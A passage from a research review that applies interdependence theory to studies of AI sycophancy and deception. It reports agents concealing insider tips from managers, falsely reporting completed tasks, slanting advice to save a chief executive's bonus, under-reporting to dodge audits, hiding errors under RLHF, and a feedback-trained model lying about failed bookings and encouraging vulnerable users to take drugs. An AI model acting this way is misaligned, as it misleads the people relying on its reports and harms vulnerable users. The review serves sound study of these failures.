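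These experiments come closest to testing future interdependence, but they varied information certainty instead. From a profile, the model can learn who the user is and what they probably want to hear, but not that they will return. To test the prediction, a researcher could give the model the same profile each time and change only whether it expects to talk to this user every week or never again.

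### Asking for candour and raising the stakes

If approval drives sycophancy, a model should be candid with a user who wants the truth, because candour would earn that user's approval. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested this on nine open-weight models by changing about a line in otherwise identical messages. Some messages contained a doubtful claim about another person, such as that a partner took the user for granted. Others described a conflict in which forum readers had blamed the user.

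| Added to the message | Agreement with doubtful claims | Siding with the user in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A plea for reassurance | +22 points | +15 points |
| An expression of distress | −1 point | +5 points |
| A request for independent judgement | −20 points | −4 points |

These figures come from a subset of the messages, on which Huang and colleagues also tried other wordings. The effects of reassurance and independence kept their direction across wordings, while the tiny effect of distress on doubtful claims changed sign. The models apparently responded more to what the user asked them to say than to the user's distress. That supports the prediction about conflict, but it also raises the same problem of obedience as the flight experiments, because a user who writes "I really need you to tell me that I am not the asshole here" has come close to giving an order.

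Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a subtler signal, the user's apparent openness to disagreement. Models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from the least open users, 17 percent from those in the middle and 14 percent from the most open. Because no order is involved, the pattern is better evidence that models adjust to what the user would like. But the comparison is less controlled, because different users sent different messages and the model that graded the replies also had access to how open each user was supposed to be.

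Pulipaka and colleagues put the request for accuracy in the assistant's standing instructions. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight models, from 27 to 3 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 64 to 7 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, the models became worse at acknowledging what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 42 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's from 1 to 15.5 percent.

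That looks like the trade-off in the business-plan example. A third set of instructions, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, largely avoided it. Gemini's sycophancy fell to 25 percent and GPT-6 Astra's to 8 percent, and neither became colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned these instructions against their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the result shows a weakness in the example, which allowed only praise or candour and left out a reply that is both candid and kind. Part of the apparent conflict between the user's present and later outcomes therefore comes from the replies that models tend to give, and a matrix that leaves out the better reply will overstate the conflict.

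The user's stakes should also affect how much a model flatters, but the theory doesn't predict in which direction. Higher stakes widen the conflict between approval and later welfare, which should mean more flattery. However, a model that gives weight to the user's welfare should flatter less when the stakes are higher, much as Gneezy's senders lied less when the receiver could lose $10.

So far, higher stakes for the user don't seem to change how sycophantic models are. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, the severity of a scenario barely affected how often models failed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points when the stakes were high and 6.9 when they were medium. This resembles the finding that a larger commission hardly changed flight recommendations. But neither study isolates the effect of stakes. In the first, the severe scenarios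 also had more persistent users, and the two influences could have cancelled out. The second shows only that profiles matter about equally at both levels, so sycophancy itself could still differ between them. A better experiment would submit the same weak business plan twice, once from someone planning a weekend hobby and once from someone about to invest their savings.

### What users like and what it costs them

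This defence also depends on users approving of sycophantic replies, and the evidence for that is weaker than is usually suggested. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people talked to an ordinary assistant, an objective one, or one of two sycophantic ones. They rated the objective assistant lowest on respect (3.66 on average, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic) and were least satisfied with it, but they did not rate the ordinary assistant significantly differently from the sycophantic ones. Models seemed cold when Pulipaka and colleagues told them to be accurate. The objective assistant may have seemed cold too, so people may have disliked its manner more than its honesty.

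Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at three large collections of human choices between replies, the kind companies use in training. The table compares how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Preferred reply was less agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 19.8% |
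| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference is harmless, because assistants should agree with users who are right. But when users made false claims about morality or other people, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether flattery earns approval therefore depends on who is judging and what the researchers asked them to judge.

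*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most participants picked a sycophantic assistant over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood, not because the advice was better. As the title indicates, their dealings with other people suffered.

Researchers have also found that sycophancy can harm users' judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others but made them trust the model more. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe how an assistant can distort a user's judgement without saying anything false. If it keeps choosing examples that fit what the user already believes, the user becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth.

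Knowing that an AI system may be sycophantic doesn't seem to protect people much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Some saw a label warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the label trusted the system less, but the label did not reliably reduce the system's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Listeners in Crawford and Sobel's model correct for any bias they know about, but these participants were swayed even though they knew the direction of the bias.

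These findings support the idea that present and later outcomes conflict, but most of the studies measured beliefs and intentions. Someone who feels less willing to apologise today may still apologise next week. None of the studies checked whether a friendship ended or a business failed.

The rescue thus describes users fairly well, but models less well. Models clearly respond to signs of what the user wants to hear, but experiments have not shown that they respond to what the user could lose.

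### When the user's opinion is evidence

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes an explanation for factual sycophancy that requires no conflict of interest. A sensible adviser changes its answer when it learns something new, and a user's opinion is new information, though weak. On this account, a sycophantic model gives that opinion too much weight.

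They tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hard multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing a wrong option and varied its source. The models chose that option more often when the endorsement came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user endorsed one wrong answer and a credible source endorsed another, models that changed their answers usually sided with the source. If the changes were mainly due to pleasing the user, the models would usually have sided with the user instead.

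In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim affected the answers about equally in both cases. They confirmed separately that the models understood who would see their answers and could act on that information when it mattered.

Shapira and colleagues' last piece of evidence comes from two small open-weight models. They identified the 1,000 weights (out of the billions of numbers that training adjusts) that seemed to contribute most to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

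Other results fit this account. Yang and colleagues' models deferred mostly on puzzles they could not solve, where a confident opinion deserves some weight. Three of Wang and colleagues' seven models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) were base models with no training on human approval, yet all seven agreed with the user's wrong answer at least 46 percent of the time. This kind of sycophancy therefore doesn't require training on approval, although such training may make it worse.

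In both versions of the experiment with the private grader, the researchers told the model that only factual accuracy would count towards its score. The result is therefore good evidence that models don't work out in the moment whether agreement will please someone. But it doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, because training on approval could have left models with a habit of overrating what users say, whoever is watching. In the theory's terms, the conflict would lie in the training and remain in the effective matrix after the situation that produced it had gone.

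Evidence alone also doesn't explain why it matters whose opinion it is. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person. This matches Wang and colleagues' result with first-person opinions. The effect of the plea for reassurance is even harder to explain by evidence, because the plea adds none and, if anything, suggests that the user has doubts. Yet it raised agreement with doubtful claims by 22 points.

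The two accounts may apply to different behaviour. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the weights behind factual sycophancy also produce excessive praise or moral approval. Treating opinions as evidence may explain most giving in on exam questions, while a learned tendency to please may explain more of the flattery in personal advice.

The accounts suggest different remedies, so it matters which is right. Shapira and colleagues warn that making a model less sycophantic can make it stubborn. When they instructed models to resist the user, the models also took less notice of reliable sources. The same pattern appears between models. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 percent of the time and a credible source's 98 percent, while the figures for Claude Opus 5 were 21 and 27 percent. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct, so Opus 5 was also rejecting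 good advice. Pulipaka and colleagues' results are more encouraging. None of the eight models they tested refused to change position when the user gave good evidence, even when the models were instructed to put accuracy first. This may be because the evidence was stronger than a bare statement that a textbook gives a certain answer.

Researchers could test directly whether an assistant treats users' opinions as evidence or tries to please them by using cases where the user believes one thing and hopes for another. Most experiments don't separate belief from hope, since people who state an opinion usually want to be right. But suppose a traveller writes, "I think 35 minutes is too short to change planes here, but I really hope I'm wrong." Compared with a neutral question, this message should make an assistant that treats opinions as evidence more likely to say that the connection is too short,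 and one that tries to please more likely to say that it will be fine. Researchers could include both airports where 35 minutes is plenty and airports where it isn't, so that neither tendency would always favour the correct answer.

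## Experiments on pressure, accountability and what can be checked

Most of the experiments so far changed whose interests clashed or what the user wanted to hear. Interdependence theory implies that it also matters who has power over the assistant and whether the other party can find out the truth. Researchers have studied these two factors mainly with agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task and then report on it. A false report from an agent usually misleads a colleague or manager, who has to rely on the report much as a customer relies on an assistant.

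### Threats and rewards

In an early experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), GPT-4 played an investment manager at a fictional company. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, traded on it and then avoided telling its manager about the tip, without being told to lie. The pressure came from events in the story. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) rebuilt the scenario with messages about a weak quarter, a lack of promising low-risk trades and a coming market downturn. Scheurer and colleagues also kept the pressure the same while varying the standing instructions, from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading, and this substantially changed how often the model made the trade.

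Shkolnikov compared the probabilities that two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, assigned to an answer that concealed the tip and to a truthful one. The prompt told the models to preserve the gains from the trade and warned that naming a non-public source would reverse the trade. An added instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. KnownLieBench showed a similar gap between agents with a business reason to lie and agents ordered to lie.

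In another test, Shkolnikov told the models to maximise returns. They became slightly more inclined to conceal the tip even when concealing it would forfeit the gains, which looks more like playing a ruthless trader than pursuing profit. The result is tentative because the models had trouble with comprehension questions about the payoffs in these conditions.

The MASK benchmark (Ren and colleagues, 2025) also put models under pressure, in 1,500 cases designed to separate dishonesty from inaccuracy. The trading experiment also varied the perceived risk of getting caught, but neither it nor MASK varied rewards or competing goals. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of pressure, rewards, competing goals and weak checking.

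DecepEval has 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair have the same facts, files and tools, but the "induced" version adds a passage meant to tempt the agent into a false report. In 550 pairs, the agent uses a tool and reports what happened. For example, it has to download an aircraft's inspection records, and the download fails with an error message. In 432 pairs, it writes, repairs or tests code. The other 550 are long-horizon tasks, in which the agent works through many steps and new information overturns an earlier record.

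Xu and colleagues tested nine recent models, with Claude Fable 5 as the judge. The judge could count a report as deceptive only if the agent had already seen the facts that the report misrepresented. In a sample of 100 cases, its verdicts matched human reviewers' verdicts 97 percent of the time. The table shows the average deception rate across the nine models.

| Type of task | Neutral version | Induced version | Increase in points |
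|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 9.8% | 51.3% | 41.6 |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% | 27.6 |
| Long-horizon | 31.3% | 87.0% | 55.7 |

The added passages increased deception in every model and every type of task. Long-horizon tasks produced a lot of deception even without the passages. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents in these tasks prioritize standing by earlier commitments and keeping the work moving over correcting the record.

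Some of the passages also contain instructions to the agent, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from temptation. In the aircraft records task, the added text is "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." In a security task, it includes an instruction to mark a ticket as completed. In an aviation safety task, it includes an offer of faster processing for the next case and an instruction to keep relying on an authorisation that has been withdrawn. The neutral version of that task includes a reminder to take the withdrawal into account, which makes honesty easier. If these published examples are typical, part of the increase comes from the agent following instructions, as in the flight experiments.

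### Do the four conditions match the theory?

Each induced passage belongs to one of four conditions, which Xu and colleagues took from theories of human fraud. These conditions correspond only loosely to the dimensions of interdependence theory, despite their similar names.

| Condition | What the added passage does | Closest dimension | Why the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Threatens a penalty or sets a strict limit | Dependence and power | The source of the threat need not be the person whom the report misleads |
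| Incentive | Offers a reward | Dependence and conflict of interest | The same problem applies to the source of the reward |
| Opportunity | Draws attention to weak checking | Information asymmetry | The recipient may be just as unable to check in the neutral version |
| Conflict | Sets two goals against each other | None | The parties' interests need not be opposed |

"Conflict" is the most misleading of these names, because this kind of tension can exist even when everyone involved has identical interests and the correspondence of outcomes is +1. In the security task, the company wants both speed and security. The agent is supposed to verify that it has disabled a stolen password before closing the ticket, but it is also under orders to close the ticket quickly.

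The aviation task shows the problem with threats and rewards, because the agent depends on one party for its reward and deceives another. The reward, faster processing, comes from a computer system, while the false report misleads a safety desk that has offered the agent nothing. An outcome matrix for the agent and the safety desk would have to either leave out the system or treat its reward as a fixed part of the agent's outcomes.

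In the aircraft records task, the recipient cannot check the agent's files in either version, so varying opportunity does not test information asymmetry, although it should be the best test of it. The added sentence is only a reminder of this and an instruction to return a download location, so any difference in behaviour comes from one or both of those.

Xu and colleagues found that all four conditions increased deception in the tool-use tasks. Incentives produced the highest rate in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the lowest in seven. Interdependence theory does not predict this order. A penalty of 10 points for an honest report and a reward of 10 points for a false one both make the false report 10 points more attractive, and the measures of dependence and correspondence use only such differences. But Xu and colleagues did not match the sizes of the threats and rewards,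 so the rewards may have been stronger than the threats.

Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks that offered an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. Deception fell from 58.7 percent with the incentive alone to 19.3 percent with all four conditions, while outright refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent. Many of the transcripts contained safety warnings, so the model may have found the heavier manipulation easier to recognise. At least for this model, adding up the reasons to deceive would give the wrong prediction. A single attractive reward in an otherwise ordinary task may be more dangerous than an obvious attempt at corruption.

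### Answering to the chief executive

DecepEval's passages change many things at once, whereas *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) changed little more than whom the model answers to. The study tested eight older models, including o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 5,757 trials. Each model advised a fictional company on how much to spend on an investment, such as a research programme costing $75,000 a quarter. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the forecast was $9.84 million, enough to earn the bonus. In the other half, it was $9.77 million, so the company would miss the target by $30,000 unless it cut spending.

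Two sentences in the standing instructions made the model accountable to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version included a request for objective recommendations and attention to long-term value. The table shows how much more of the budget the models recommended cutting when the bonus was at risk than when it was safe.

| The model reports to | Additional cut, in percentage points |
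|---|---|
| Chief executive | +8.1 |
| Board | +3.5 |
| Outside auditor | +4.3 |

A forecast just below target might reasonably make any adviser more cautious about spending, so the important comparison is between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to someone else. The difference between the chief executive and the auditor is 3.8 points, which chance could plausibly produce (p = 0.065 one-sided, 0.129 two-sided). Combining the auditor and board trials gives a difference of 4.2 points and somewhat stronger evidence (p = 0.027 one-sided, 0.055 two-sided).

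Three other checks make the result more convincing. In one, So and Imas included a decision about buying equipment, which would not affect operating income under accounting rules. The threat to the bonus made no detectable difference there, whoever the model reported to, so the models were not just avoiding expense whenever the company was close to its target.

In a follow-up with four models, the model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. A threatened bonus increased the recommended cut by 12.2 points when it was the chief executive's and by 4.2 points when it was the other executive's. This 8.0-point difference has a one-sided p-value of 0.008 and appeared in all four models. The follow-up provides better evidence than the main experiment that models give extra weight to their supervisor's interests.

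The size of the cuts also suggests that models sometimes chose a figure to save the bonus. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended a cut of exactly $30,000, just enough to save it, in 46 of 638 trials. Models reporting to the auditor did so in 14 of 636. When the bonus was safe, only one of 1,275 recommendations was for that amount. So and Imas treat this check as exploratory, but it is hard to explain the exact figure any other way.

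Loyalty to a person is still only one possible explanation. The models may treat any target they find in the documents as the company's goal, and take a supervisor's target more seriously than another executive's. In a third version of the follow-up, the company's public earnings forecast was at risk instead of anybody's bonus, and the models recommended an additional cut of 13.6 points. The comparison is rough because the earnings version differed from the others in several ways.

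Another follow-up stated how much future value the company would lose by cutting the research programme. The difference between reporting to the chief executive and to the auditor grew to 7.8 points in six models. But it came mostly from models reporting to the auditor, which recommended smaller cuts when the bonus was at risk. Models reporting to the chief executive hardly responded to the threatened bonus (+0.9 points). So and Imas left out a seventh model because its results went strongly in the opposite direction. Including it reduces the difference to 4.2 points.

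In the theory's terms, the chief executive has power over the model, and the model favours the chief executive's interests. This fits the prediction that assistants flatter people who control something the assistants are supposed to secure. It also reverses the booking site case, because the assistant favours the person it is talking to at the expense of the company that deployed it. However, the person the model reports to also reads its recommendation, so the model may have been giving its reader welcome news regardless of the reader's power. Separating these two explanations would require a model that reports to the board but writes its recommendation for the chief executive.

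Not all of this is deception, since the models often mentioned the bonus as a reason for cutting. When the bonus was at risk, 41 percent of the explanations addressed to the auditor mentioned it. Some recommendations were less open. In one trial, a model calculated in its written reasoning that the cut would save the bonus, then added that the bonus should not be the main reason. Its explanation to the chief executive left out the bonus and recommended ending the programme because of the risks after its lead chemist had left. So and Imas caution that a short explanation leaves out many things, so one omission does not prove intent to conceal.

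Telling four models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and that they should ignore it reduced the additional cut from 9.7 to 1.9 points. Asking models to disclose conflicts of interest before making a recommendation had a smaller and uncertain effect.

### When the recipient cannot check

The prediction about information asymmetry is that agents will deceive more when the recipient cannot discover the truth, and DecepEval seems to support it. The deception rate in induced tasks was 37 percent for software, compared with 73 to 74 percent for medicine, law and finance. Xu and colleagues suggest that running tests on code exposes false claims more easily than reviewing a medical or legal file.

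Differences in task type weaken the comparison. The software category contains exactly the same 432 pairs as the coding tasks, while the other categories mix tool-use and long-horizon tasks. Those two types together average about 69 percent, so medicine, law and finance are only slightly above what their mix of tasks would produce. Coding and tool-use tasks had almost the same rate of deception in their neutral versions. In the induced versions, seven of the nine models deceived less in coding, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived far more there.

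The tests in the coding tasks may not help the recipient much either. In one published example, the agent finds a bug, leaves it in place and reports that the task is complete and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, because none of them covers the faulty code, so a recipient who reran them would find nothing wrong. The researchers' hidden tests revealed the bug, but the judge could not treat a hidden-test failure alone as evidence that an agent had lied. This rule protects agents that made honest mistakes, but it may also lower the measured rate of deception in coding.

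Shkolnikov ran a better experiment with the trading scenario, keeping the task the same and changing only what the manager knew. In one version, the manager knew only what the model reported about the origin of the trade. In the other, the manager had already seen the tip and knew that the model had received it before the announcement. The model's report did not affect the company's gains in either version. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not know about it.

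These averages combine results that varied greatly with the wording of the manager's question. Some questions were positive, such as "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?", and others were negative, such as whether the model had been unaware of the merger until the announcement. The manager's ignorance increased the preference for concealment by 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was positive, but by 8 points and 1 point when it was negative.

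The version with the informed manager also repeats that the model heard about the merger early, which is the correct answer to the question. A model that relied on the most recent statement of the facts would therefore be more truthful in that version, without considering what the manager could be made to believe. In a follow-up, Shkolnikov tried different wordings in which the manager had a complete, partial or missing record of the trade's origin. The results were inconclusive, partly because the models did not reliably distinguish the partial record from the others.

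Bargaining is a more natural setting for one side to know more than the other. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had models bargain with each other over the price of groceries. Each side had a limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. In some trials, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. In one conversation, a seller that could accept $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price".

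A judge rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full help against its own interest), with 1 for statements that are technically true but misleading and 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which fits the theory's prediction for a party that wants to avoid outright lies. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not rate honesty when both sides knew both limits, so their results don't show whether the models would have misled a fully informed partner less.

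The misleading claims brought the informed side no advantage overall. Buyers who did not know the seller's limit captured between 58 and 70 percent of the available gain, and uninformed sellers did about as well. Economic theory predicts instead that a party that knows the other's limit should be able to push the price towards it. A model with private information may therefore mislead people without being able to use that information effectively.

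### Audits, reputation and penalties

Checking can also encourage silence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A checker can test such a report by changing one part of the question several times and counting how often the answer changes. Testing everything is expensive, so the checker has to choose. The model loses points according to the squared difference between its report and the test result:

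expected loss for one part = chance of a check × [(report − true influence)² + random error]

Suppose the true influence of one part is 0.5 and the checker makes three changes. The random error is then 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083. If the checker chooses parts at random and tests half of them, an honest report of 0.5 loses about 0.04 points on average and a false report of 0 loses about 0.17, so the honest report scores better. If the checker instead concentrates on the parts that the model calls important, a model that reports 0 for every part avoids all checks and loses nothing, while an honest model still loses points through random error.

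Zhang and colleagues explained the payoffs to five commercial models and let them choose how to report. The models switched almost completely between understating the influences and reporting them truthfully when the rule for choosing what to check changed. Similarly, a traveller who checks only what an assistant mentions might discover a false departure time, but not a commission that the assistant leaves out.

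Models may be less sensitive to checking when the prompt does not state its consequences in numbers. When So and Imas added a sentence about outside review to the instructions of models reporting to the chief executive, the addition did not detectably reduce the effect of the bonus. Similarly, models in the cheap-talk experiments adjusted to a conflict of interest when the prompt gave it as a number.

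Markets offer another way to test whether checking works, because customers can switch sellers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play experts and customers in a market for services that customers cannot judge, such as medical treatment. Each customer has a small or a big problem, and only the expert knows which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both.

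In one version, customers cannot see which treatment they received, so an expert can provide the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. In another, they can see it, and an expert could still choose the wrong treatment, but theory predicts that competition will prevent this. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 from either and has no reason to choose the wrong one. If the prices were 3 and 9, the expert would earn more from the expensive treatment and would always recommend it. Customers who understood this would go to an expert who earns the same from both treatments.

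The GPT-5.1 customers mostly looked for low prices and ignored what the difference between the prices implied. Making the treatment visible worked no better than having no rule, and experts kept cheating unless their instructions gave them some concern for others. Being able to check a fact therefore helps someone little if they do not know what it implies about the other party's incentives.

Erlei and Meub also tested future interdependence by letting customers recognise the same experts over 16 rounds. This often reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment but increased unnecessary treatment. The effects were small and inconsistent. Repeated dealings were predicted to discourage lies that customers can discover. That requires customers to punish dishonest experts, but these customers mostly chose experts by price.

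A financial guarantee would give customers more direct power. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) analyses an online market where sellers can back a claim about quality with money held by a third party, and buyers can challenge the claim if the goods fall short. In theory, if buyers respond sensibly, sellers will describe guaranteed goods honestly, and without guarantees the market for high-quality goods will collapse. The theory also predicts that reputation alone will not prevent any deception when demand is so high that sellers can always find a buyer.

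Rules that prevent one kind of cheating can leave room for another. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated a market where a liability rule forced experts to solve the customer's problem but let them choose what to charge. Every customer used the market under this rule, but the experts always overcharged unless they were instructed to avoid unequal outcomes. Even experts instructed to maximise everyone's combined gains overcharged, although they had cheated very little when customers could see the treatment. Overcharging moves money from the customer to the expert without reducing their combined gains, so an expert that values only those gains has no reason to avoid it.

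## Training studies: how rewards give a model something at stake

The prompts in these experiments offered models commissions, bonuses and points, but no model ever received any. A critic could therefore reject the whole approach, arguing that a language model gains nothing from a sale and loses nothing when the customer learns about the commission, so it has no outcomes that could conflict with the user's. The index of correspondence is consistent with this objection, because it is exactly zero whenever one party has nothing at stake.

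In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) respond to a similar objection, that AI systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense and only their designers' intentions count. They look instead at a system's "effective intent" (the outcomes it prioritises in practice) and its "effective belief" (how it represents reality internally). Researchers can estimate both without settling whether the model wants or believes anything.

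Training provides a similar answer to the objection about outcomes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training makes the assistant more likely to give replies with high predicted ratings. The reward can set the weights in the assistant's effective matrix even if the assistant doesn't enjoy a high rating.

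This answer is also easier to test than most claims about an effective matrix, because researchers know the training reward before they see any of the model's responses. They can change the reward, keep the conversations the same and measure whether the model's honesty changes.

### What raters cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses mathematically what RLHF should produce when raters see only part of what the model did. These raters score what they believe happened, so training favours whatever looks best to them.

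In the paper's main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program, CUDA. The driver is worth 1 point. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation succeeds and −5 if it fails. The rater reads only a log, and the assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of it. Raters dislike hidden failures, so hiding one carries a further penalty, set at 5 points here. When the log mentions only the driver, the rater has to guess whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. The last two columns show how the rater values each case if they think a hidden failure is 20 or 60 percent likely.

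| What happened after the driver was installed | True value | Rater's value, 20% suspicion | Rater's value, 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant stopped | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −9 | −1 | −5 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 | 11 |

When the rater's suspicion is 20 percent, a hidden failure looks better than a visible one, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. This happens whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for hiding. In this case, that threshold is one half.

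A more suspicious rater stops the assistant from hiding errors but can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 20 percent chance of installing. Trying is worth −1 on average and stopping is worth 1, so the assistant should stop. But a rater with 60 percent suspicion takes stopping as a sign of a hidden failure and scores it −5. Training therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to leave the errors visible.

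In the first problem, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the results more and the ratings improve. In the second, called overjustification, raters underestimate the results less but the results get worse. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the behaviour with the best ratings is not truly the best and the truly best behaviour does not get the best ratings. The proof assumes that the same event always looks the same to the rater.

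The conflict of interest in this example exists only because the rater can't see everything. Nobody wants the user to fare badly, and if the rater had full information, the reward would match the user's interests. Conflict of interest and information asymmetry are therefore less separate in training than they look in the theory.

The result also depends on raters not knowing how the assistant behaves. A rater who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would reward the assistant correctly on average, much as Crawford and Sobel's listener corrects for a known bias. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

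### People misled by trained models

The theorem describes what perfect training would produce. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether actual training makes models better at misleading people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

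The rewards were automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used a reward model trained on either people's judgements of similar arguments or votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests. Forty-five people then judged the models' work. They had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. The table shows how often they accepted incorrect work.

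| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the work became barely more accurate. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the full set but failed the judge's first test. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong.

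*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious problems in the study's code. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models received no passages at all. The model therefore usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't tell whether its answers were right, so it could only learn to sound right.

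Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model that wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or how it answered, as well as on the missing text.

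They didn't repeat the tests on people or rerun the other two versions, but they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They don't dispute the general risk. In 2025, a change to the rewards for GPT-4o made the assistant more sycophantic.

Wen and colleagues' numbers are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But the original and corrected experiments together fit Lang and colleagues' argument, because rewarding approval improved accuracy once the reward model could check the answer against the passage.

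### Training on users' ratings

Providers can also train models on feedback from users themselves, such as a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on the ratings of its latest conversations.

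In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to book something such as a flight, and the booking software returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded. At other times it ignored the error, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

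A traveller without a ticket will eventually find out, but only after giving the rating. Training covered only one or two turns of conversation, so the traveller's later anger could not affect the reward, and future interdependence could not influence what the model learned.

In another scenario, the researchers tested whether a model would single out vulnerable people. Users told the assistant about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, while the others preferred proper advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behave well with everyone else. The prompts originally described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the assistant, but the model still targeted them when the researchers left out that description.

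This is good evidence that training can make a model behave differently with different kinds of users. It also shows that averages can mislead, because an assistant that harms 2 percent of users looks safe in most conversations. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking. The filter evidently caught false statements more reliably than manipulation.

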